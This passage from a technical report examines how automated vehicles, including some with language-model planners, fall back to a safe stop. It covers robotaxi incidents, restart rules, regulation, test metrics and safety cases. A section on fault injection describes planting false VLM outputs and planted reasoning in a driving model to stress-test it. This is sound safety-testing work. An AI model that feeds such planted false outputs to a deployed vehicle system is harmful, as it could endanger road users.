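A Cruise robotaxi did much worse harm in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, and the robotaxi then ran over the same person and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian underneath it. Cruise suspended its driverless service nationwide that month. The dragging happened because the car moved again after stopping, although *When Stopping Fails* presents this as a case in which a sudden stop made matters worse.

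Pulling over usually leads to a better MRC than stopping in a lane, so a fixed ranking of stopping places would have favored what the Cruise car did. After a collision, the ranking should not apply until someone has confirmed that nobody is under the car or touching it. The UN clause on staying put after a collision would prevent this kind of injury, though it would also make obstructions last longer.

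Waymo's trouble on freeways came from cars that failed to stop or turn away. In April and May 2026, its cars drove into freeway construction zones six times around Phoenix, and seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area (The Washington Times (2026)). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars either did not recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

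The problem returned between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. Waymo then updated its software to reduce such incidents, but three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

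California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then halted freeway trips in its other markets. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. At the end of the month, it was still working on a permanent fix and keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

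Removing freeways from the operational design domain (ODD) is a fallback for a whole fleet. It does not depend on any single car detecting that it is in trouble, which helps when the cars have repeatedly failed to do so. Slowing down would not always have been enough. Waymo had already recalled cars in May because, on faster roads, they might slow but not stop for a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)).

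These accounts, from the power cut to the freeway closures, are evidence of what happens when driverless cars stop or move at the wrong time. None identifies a language model as the cause, but a car with a language-model planner would face the same traffic, police officers and remote assistance queues.

### Who may restart a stopped car

The rules differ on who can allow a car to leave an MRC. Kröger and Brettin compare them.

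| Rule | Who decides |
|---|---|
| EU regulation | The car's self-checks, an operator or both must confirm that the cause is gone |
| ISO 23793-1 | A person must always take part |
| Germany | A remote operator reviews the maneuvers that the ADS proposes and approves one; if the car asks, the operator suggests another |
| Switzerland | A remote operator reviews the proposals; if the ADS cannot move the car itself, only a driver on the spot may do so |

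ISO requires a person to approve a restart, which protects against a car restarting when its software has wrongly assessed it as fit to drive. But after an event like the power cut, this requirement could also send hundreds of restart requests to the same few operators.

Before restarting the car, the operator must check that the cause of the stop is gone and that the sensors, brakes, computers and power supply work well enough for the trip ahead. The operator also needs to understand the traffic around the car, talk to the passengers if necessary and find a safe way back into it. The Cruise and school bus cases suggest also checking that nobody is in contact with the car and that no officer, sign or signal still requires it to stay. After the restart, somebody has to watch how the car performs.

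Much of this information comes from the car itself, which is a problem if faulty sensors caused the stop. Kröger and Brettin also expect operators to make mistakes because they may have little to do for hours and then have to grasp an unfamiliar situation quickly, perhaps while looking after several other vehicles.

It is also harder to tell when a planner's uncertainty has been resolved than when bad weather has passed. If a car stopped because of heavy rain, the operator can check whether the rain has ended. If it stopped because its planner could not interpret an officer's gesture, a lower uncertainty score might only mean that the officer has walked out of view. A lower score alone should therefore not restart the car. It should restart on positive evidence, such as a clear signal to go or an operator's answer to the original question.

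If a fault stops the car in a motorway lane, the operator can try to bring it slowly to the shoulder. But the connection may drop on the way, or the fault may make the car swerve into the next lane, where it would be in even more danger. Kröger and Brettin conclude that an operator may have to choose between leaving a car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk, and that this could raise legal problems.

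A car on the shoulder is safer where it is, but returning to fast traffic is risky even if the car is working properly. Accelerating at 2 m/s², it needs 14 seconds and 193 meters to reach 100 km/h. If the shoulder is too short for that, it has to accelerate in the traffic lane. Vehicles approaching at 120 km/h cover 463 meters in 14 seconds, so the car needs a gap of at least 270 meters behind it to avoid making them brake. An operator might reasonably leave a working car on the shoulder until traffic thins out.

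Kröger and Brettin looked for such problems by drawing "scenario trees", which start from one cause and branch at yes-or-no questions. Many branches ended with the car returning to traffic for a while, sometimes with part of its ADS defective, which places more responsibility on the operator. The rules they reviewed barely cover how to handle such partial failures or how to remove a car that cannot continue.

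Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive automatically in places where nobody could resolve a stop. This extends the principle Brettin and colleagues proposed for remote driving, that the decision to enter a road should include how the car would get out of a stop there. The scenario trees cover only five of nearly 30 causes and come from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people, so they show what could go wrong but not how often.

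They also cover only private cars. A fleet may need more space than the shoulder has, and restarting all its cars at once could recreate the congestion that stopped them. During the San Francisco outage, Waymo had its cars pull over and then returned them to its depots in waves.

### Rules on blocking emergency services

California and Texas have responded to robotaxis that got in the way of emergency crews. California's AB 1777 covers how driverless vehicles and first responders interact at emergency scenes. San Francisco officials expect Waymo to follow its communication protocols and respect geofences, areas marked on a digital map that the cars must avoid. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new rules in Texas require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets.

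A geofence can keep more cars from driving into a fire scene, but it does less for a car already there and waiting for an operator's answer. The message that sets up the geofence also requires a working network. City officials and Waymo agree that companies rely too heavily on first responders to remove disabled cars. An emergency plan should therefore state who will move a stranded car and how quickly they can reach it.

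A fallback plan also needs to cover passengers. Before ruling on a request from Waymo in August 2026, CPUC staff asked the company for its procedures for keeping passengers safe during operational disruptions (CPUC (2026)). Waymo generally advises passengers in a car that cannot proceed to stay seated with their seatbelts on, though they may leave if they judge it best.

The CPUC also collects data on "stoppage events", which it defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that, without an expert review of each event, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help. The definition also takes little account of harm. It excludes a 90-second stop that blocks a fire engine but includes a ten-minute wait for help in an empty side street. To judge a fallback by its effect on other people, a regulator would also need to know where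 each car stopped and whom it held up.

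## Testing the fallback and making the safety case

Before selling its cars, a maker also needs to know where they stop and whom they hold up. Its engineers have to cause the problems on purpose, record what the car does, and argue from the results that the car is safe enough.

### What to measure

No single measure is enough, because a bad design can do well on any one of them.

| Measure | How to count it | A bad design that does well |
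|---|---|---|
| Missed triggers | Share of cases that needed a fallback in which none began | A car that stops for everything |
| False triggers per hour | Needless fallbacks in ordinary driving | A car that never stops |
| Time from fault to maneuver | From the start of the fault to the first change in speed or steering | A car that brakes at every flicker in the score |
| Share of maneuvers reaching a stop | MRMs completed, divided by MRMs begun | A car that always halts in its lane |
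| Quality of the stopping place | The place used, compared with the best one within reach | A damaged car that drives a long way to find a lay-by |

Engineers can count missed triggers reliably only in tests where they know that a fallback was needed. They have to count false triggers in ordinary driving, because scenes chosen to be difficult contain too few chances for a needless stop. When engineers measure the time from a fault to the start of the maneuver, the slowest cases matter more than the average. If the response to one fault in 20 takes three seconds, a car at 120 km/h travels 100 meters in those cases before the maneuver starts.

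The share of maneuvers that reach a stop is a useful measure only for maneuvers that should end in a minimal risk condition (MRC). To score where the car stops, engineers can reuse the costs used to set the trigger, counting only how much the cost of the chosen place exceeds that of the best place the car could have reached.

The trigger needs a measure of its own, the risk-coverage curve. For every possible threshold *t*, it plots the share of decisions that the system keeps (coverage) against the error rate among them (risk):

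$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[u_i \le t] \qquad \text{risk}(t) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[u_i \le t]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[u_i \le t]}$$

Here *u* is the uncertainty score, *e* is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and **1**[ ] is 1 when the condition inside holds. This coverage is unrelated to the coverage of prediction sets. The table uses the planner from the first example, which chose a lane at 1,000 sets of roadworks. It made 40 mistakes at 95% confidence and 80 at 60% confidence.

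| Coverage | Risk with this planner's score | With a random score | With a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 88% | 8.2% | 12% | 0% |
| 80% | 5% | 12% | 0% |
| 50% | 5% | 12% | 0% |

Below 80% coverage the curve is flat, because the remaining 800 decisions all have the same score and engineers can only discard them at random. The 5% error rate that remains comes from confident errors. The curve also treats all errors as equally bad and leaves out what the car does instead of following the planner, so engineers can use it to compare two scores but not to show that a fallback is safe.

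### Causing each fault on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault into a system to see how it responds. Each run needs a matching run without the fault, with the same traffic and starting conditions, so that any difference comes from the fault. In *Alpha*, a study of a simulated robot arm, Joy (2026) also ran every fault with a scripted planner in place of the language model. With stale observations, a slipping grip or unreachable targets, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 runs. Without the scripted planner, it would have been easy to blame the language model for failures that occurred with both planners.

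**Ambiguous scenes.** Engineers can stage a junction twice, once with a clear gesture from a police officer and once with a half-finished one, and record whether the uncertainty score rises and the car slows. They can also test misleading text. *VLA-RISK* adds words such as "go" to recorded road scenes that call for stopping, and gives models contradictory instructions. Faulty sensors can also make a clear scene ambiguous. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists combinations worth testing, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture and so scatters light in complex ways.

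**Planted false outputs.** Engineers can simulate a confidently wrong VLM by using test software to intercept its report of a blocked lane and replace it with "clear" at 97% confidence. But planting a false statement does not always make the vehicle act on it. *VLADriveBench* (2026) describes tests on an empty simulated street that planted reasoning about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light in ORION, a driving VLA. The car should have braked, but it sped up to an average of more than 8 m/s, compared with 6.45 m/s without the planted reasoning. To test a geometric check, engineers should therefore plant the bad trajectory itself, or confirm that the planted words produced one.

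Injected faults can also be weaker than intended. Joy requested sensor delays of 0.56 to 1.5 seconds, but the software stored only half a second of history, so every delay was 0.5 seconds. A tester who recorded only the requested delays would have concluded that the arm tolerated 1.5 seconds.

Malformed output is the easiest false output to catch. When Joy deleted parts of the language model's plans, a format check rejected them and returned an empty plan, so the robot arm did nothing. Doing nothing is safe for an arm at a table, but a moving car with an empty plan still needs a default action, and the test has to continue until the car has completed that action.

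*SWIFT* (2026) reports the effects of delayed answers on a driving model with no fallback. In simulation, the car kept its last throttle, brake and steering commands until new ones arrived.

| Delay | Driving score (out of 100) | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 52% |
| 500 ms | 50.2 | Not stated here |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 0.9% |

A fallback for late answers should do much better than the last row. The software around the model can make a large difference. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a delay of 400 milliseconds cut a robot-arm model's success rate from 97% to 1%, but software that waited for the arm to settle and then planned again solved the problem without changing the model. A car needs a different remedy because traffic keeps moving, but testing the model alone would be just as misleading.

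Tests on a real car reveal effects that a simulator may lack. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose models drove a Toyota Corolla that kept moving while they computed, as long as a motion command was still running. The median time before a new command ranged from 4.9 seconds for Astra to 22.2 seconds for Fable. The wheel also took a median of 4.0 seconds to make most of a steering change when the car started from rest, compared with 1.9 seconds when it was rolling, because the power steering turned the wheel only once the car moved. A fallback that stops the car can therefore delay the next maneuver.

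Engineers should test the fallback by cutting the connection before a request, while the car waits for a reply, and halfway through a maneuver, for periods from a fraction of a second to several minutes. They should also test a server that keeps sending heartbeats but never answers. Research benchmarks often leave such cases out. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) queries a VLM over a network connection four times a second and halts the batch of tests if a run contains no valid model output. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but it means that missing answers, which a fallback has to handle, don't affect the score.

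### Why recorded drives are not enough

In an open-loop test, engineers play back a recorded drive and compare the planner's trajectory with what the recorded car did. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the car's actions change what it sees next.

Recordings are good for counting false triggers because they are inexpensive, real and mostly uneventful. Engineers can also use them to check whether a trigger fires, but not whether the maneuver works. If the car brakes one second into the recording, the images continue as though it had kept its speed, and the truck behind it does not react, so the rest of the test is unrealistic.

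Small errors also build up in a closed loop, since each one changes the next image. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) notes that planners with accurate trajectories on recordings can still collide in interactive scenes. Excessive caution is just as hard to see in a replay, though *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that it can make a car freeze. In *WorkIng* (2026), two planners had almost the same overall score in simulated roadworks, but one completed more of the route (80% against 76%) and the other broke fewer rules. A replay could not have revealed this trade-off, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

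Ordinary recordings can still be used for testing. *CriticalScenes* (2026) describes a method that turns them into photorealistic collision-course scenes in which the planner's choices affect what happens next. The results depend on how realistically the simulated drivers behave, because if the following truck always brakes in time, every in-lane stop will look safe.

### How many trials are enough

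Suppose a fallback fails with probability *p* each time it is needed. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, engineers need 29,956 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total, and if two fail, about 63,000. A system that only just meets the target will rarely pass. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the allowed rate, has a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

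Each trial is one occasion when a car needs a fallback. If that happens once every 1,000 hours of driving, 30,000 trials take 30 million hours on the road. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day would need 1,000 days. In simulation, 30,000 trials of 30 seconds each come to 250 hours of driving, which several computers can run overnight.

Simulation can easily produce trials that are not independent. Engineers might take 300 recorded junctions and vary the weather and traffic at each in 100 ways, giving 30,000 runs. If all the versions of a junction tend to succeed or fail together, the runs provide little more information than 300 independent trials, and the bound is about 1% rather than 0.01%. The bound also applies only to the mix of scenes tested. Failure-free runs on dry motorways don't limit how high the failure rate could be in tunnels, so a maker that wants the 0.01% bound for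 both needs 30,000 independent trials of each.

### One claim from a safety case

The law firm Sidley describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and supports each with an argument and evidence. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) supports the use of safety cases but objects to the UN's detailed prescriptions. It also notes that the global regulation does not specify whether the required independent reviewer must come from outside the company.

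Nobody could support the claim "the vehicle reaches an MRC when the planner is confidently wrong", because a path based on a misread gesture can pass every check. A maker could defend a narrower claim: "if the planner confidently chooses a path blocked by a solid object, on a motorway at up to 120 km/h, the vehicle reaches an MRC without hitting the object". The argument for it has four steps.

| Step | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
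|---|---|---|
| Lidar detects the object at least 156 meters away | Track tests with many objects, in rain and spray | Objects that both lidar and the planner miss |
| The overlap check rejects the path | Closed-loop runs with planted trajectories | Planted errors may differ from real ones |
| The car brakes and stops | Verification of the simple controller, track tests | Worn tires, a truck close behind |
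| The stopping place is acceptable | Comparison with the best place within reach | Real drivers may react worse than simulated ones |

The 156 meters is the distance the car needs to stop when it brakes at 4 m/s² after a half-second delay. If engineers test the four steps separately and show with 95% confidence that each fails less than once in 10,000 times, the whole chain could still fail up to four times in 10,000. Their confidence in that total could be as low as 80%, because the four 5% chances of error can add up. To show with 95% confidence that the whole chain fails less than once in 10,000 times, they would need about 175,000 failure-free trials of each step, compared with 30,000 of the whole chain. Engineers should therefore use whole-chain tests to support the claimed failure rate and single-step tests to find where a failure came from.

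The weakest step is the lidar detection, because the evidence has to come from scenes where the planner was wrong. Engineers can search their fleet's logs for moments when the planner reported a clear lane and lidar detected an object. This search finds real errors, but only the ones that lidar caught, so lidar will appear to have caught them all. To find the errors that both missed, engineers need another source, such as people who label the images, takeovers by safety drivers, or the car's closer view of the same spot a few seconds later. Such cases are rare, so the bound on this step will probably be much looser than on the others, and to be honest in the safety case, engineers would have to give that looser figure for the whole claim.

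### What the UN guidance asks for

The UN regulations, one of which is not yet in force, require makers to test the fallback sufficiently but set no number. In February 2026 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that makers face an "infinite test space" without a benchmark for "sufficient" validation. The European Commission's proposed guidance of April 2026, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, leaves this problem unsolved. It relates "sufficient" to the scope of the fallback tests and encourages makers to justify their choice of scenarios and the overall number. The revision also removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. A maker could therefore offer 200 well-argued scenarios, and an authority that wanted 30,000 trials would find no figure in the guidance to support that demand.

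Under a Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an authority can run its own tests, which may be virtual and may take place inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. Makers must document the limits of their simulation tools. If an authority's test suggests a failure, the maker repeats the test and the two discuss any difference in results (GlobalAutoRegs). One repeat proves little for a fallback, because a fault that occurs in one run out of 100 has a 99% chance of not recurring in the next.

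After a vehicle goes on sale, the maker has to report certain events, including a failure to reach an MRC when one was necessary. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International pointed out in April 2026 that the regulation does not require a report when a vehicle reaches an MRC in an unsafe place, or when it comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. For example, the maker would not have to report a car that reached an MRC by stopping just past a bend on a motorway.

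The drafters did not close the gap. In July they added the case of an ADS that does not reach a safe state as its safety case describes, and removed the provisions on the chosen stopping place. They deferred the question of how to treat a stopping place that may have contributed to a collision before the car moved again (GlobalAutoRegs). A maker could partly fill the gap by defining acceptable stopping places precisely in its safety case, since a worse stop might then count as a departure from the documented response, but that possibility also gives makers a reason to keep the definition vague.

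The guidance on other events is uneven. Its examples of reportable communication problems include an interrupted remote interaction (GlobalAutoRegs), which would cover a lost link to a remote operator. Needing remote help to get through a situation is also on the list, but the drafters agreed to give no guidance on reporting it (GlobalAutoRegs). Makers may therefore count these requests differently, which would make fleets hard to compare after an event like the San Francisco power cut.

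Makers can look for warning signs before anyone is hurt. The Commission tested two such indicators on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 88%, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 83%. A maker could record the same two measures for the vehicle behind during every fallback maneuver, which would reveal some of the conflicts that the UN rules leave unreported.

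### Testing again after an update

An update can make a planner more accurate but its fallback less safe. Suppose the developers of the roadworks planner retrain it, and its errors fall from 120 to 100 in 1,000. The trigger still fires when the planner's confidence is below 80%.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at all 1,000 sites | 120 | 100 |
| Decisions at 95% confidence | 800 | 950 |
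| Errors among these, which the trigger lets through | 40 | 80 |
| Risk among kept decisions | 5% | 8.4% |
| Fallbacks | 200 | 50 |

Twice as many wrong choices now get past the trigger, although passengers and developers may think the car has improved because it interrupts fewer trips and chooses the right lane more often. Engineers would see the change in a new risk-coverage curve, and they should set the threshold again from fresh calibration scenes after every update. They also need a new curve after storing the same model at lower precision, which can change the probabilities, or after installing new camera software.

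A thousand labeled scenes are enough to reveal a change this large, but detecting a rise in missed triggers from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would take well over 100,000 trials of each version. Old trials of the whole chain don't count toward the bound for a new planner, though earlier evidence about an unchanged part, such as the braking controller, remains valid. Makers therefore need a simulator that can repeat the full set of trials, plus every past failure, for each release. The Waymo release that led cars to pass stopped school buses had changed how the cars predicted other road users, so a test limited to the school-bus rule might have missed the problem.

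The UN working group has listed system updates for its next round of amendments. The Dutch proposal to regulate AI through makers' internal processes covers how makers control changes, and is meant to avoid a new approval for each model update. Monthly approvals would be slow, and delaying an update can leave vehicles driving with a known fault. But the proposal would protect the fallback only if the maker's process blocks any release that raises the risk among decisions the planner keeps instead of handing to the fallback, even if the new planner is better on average.
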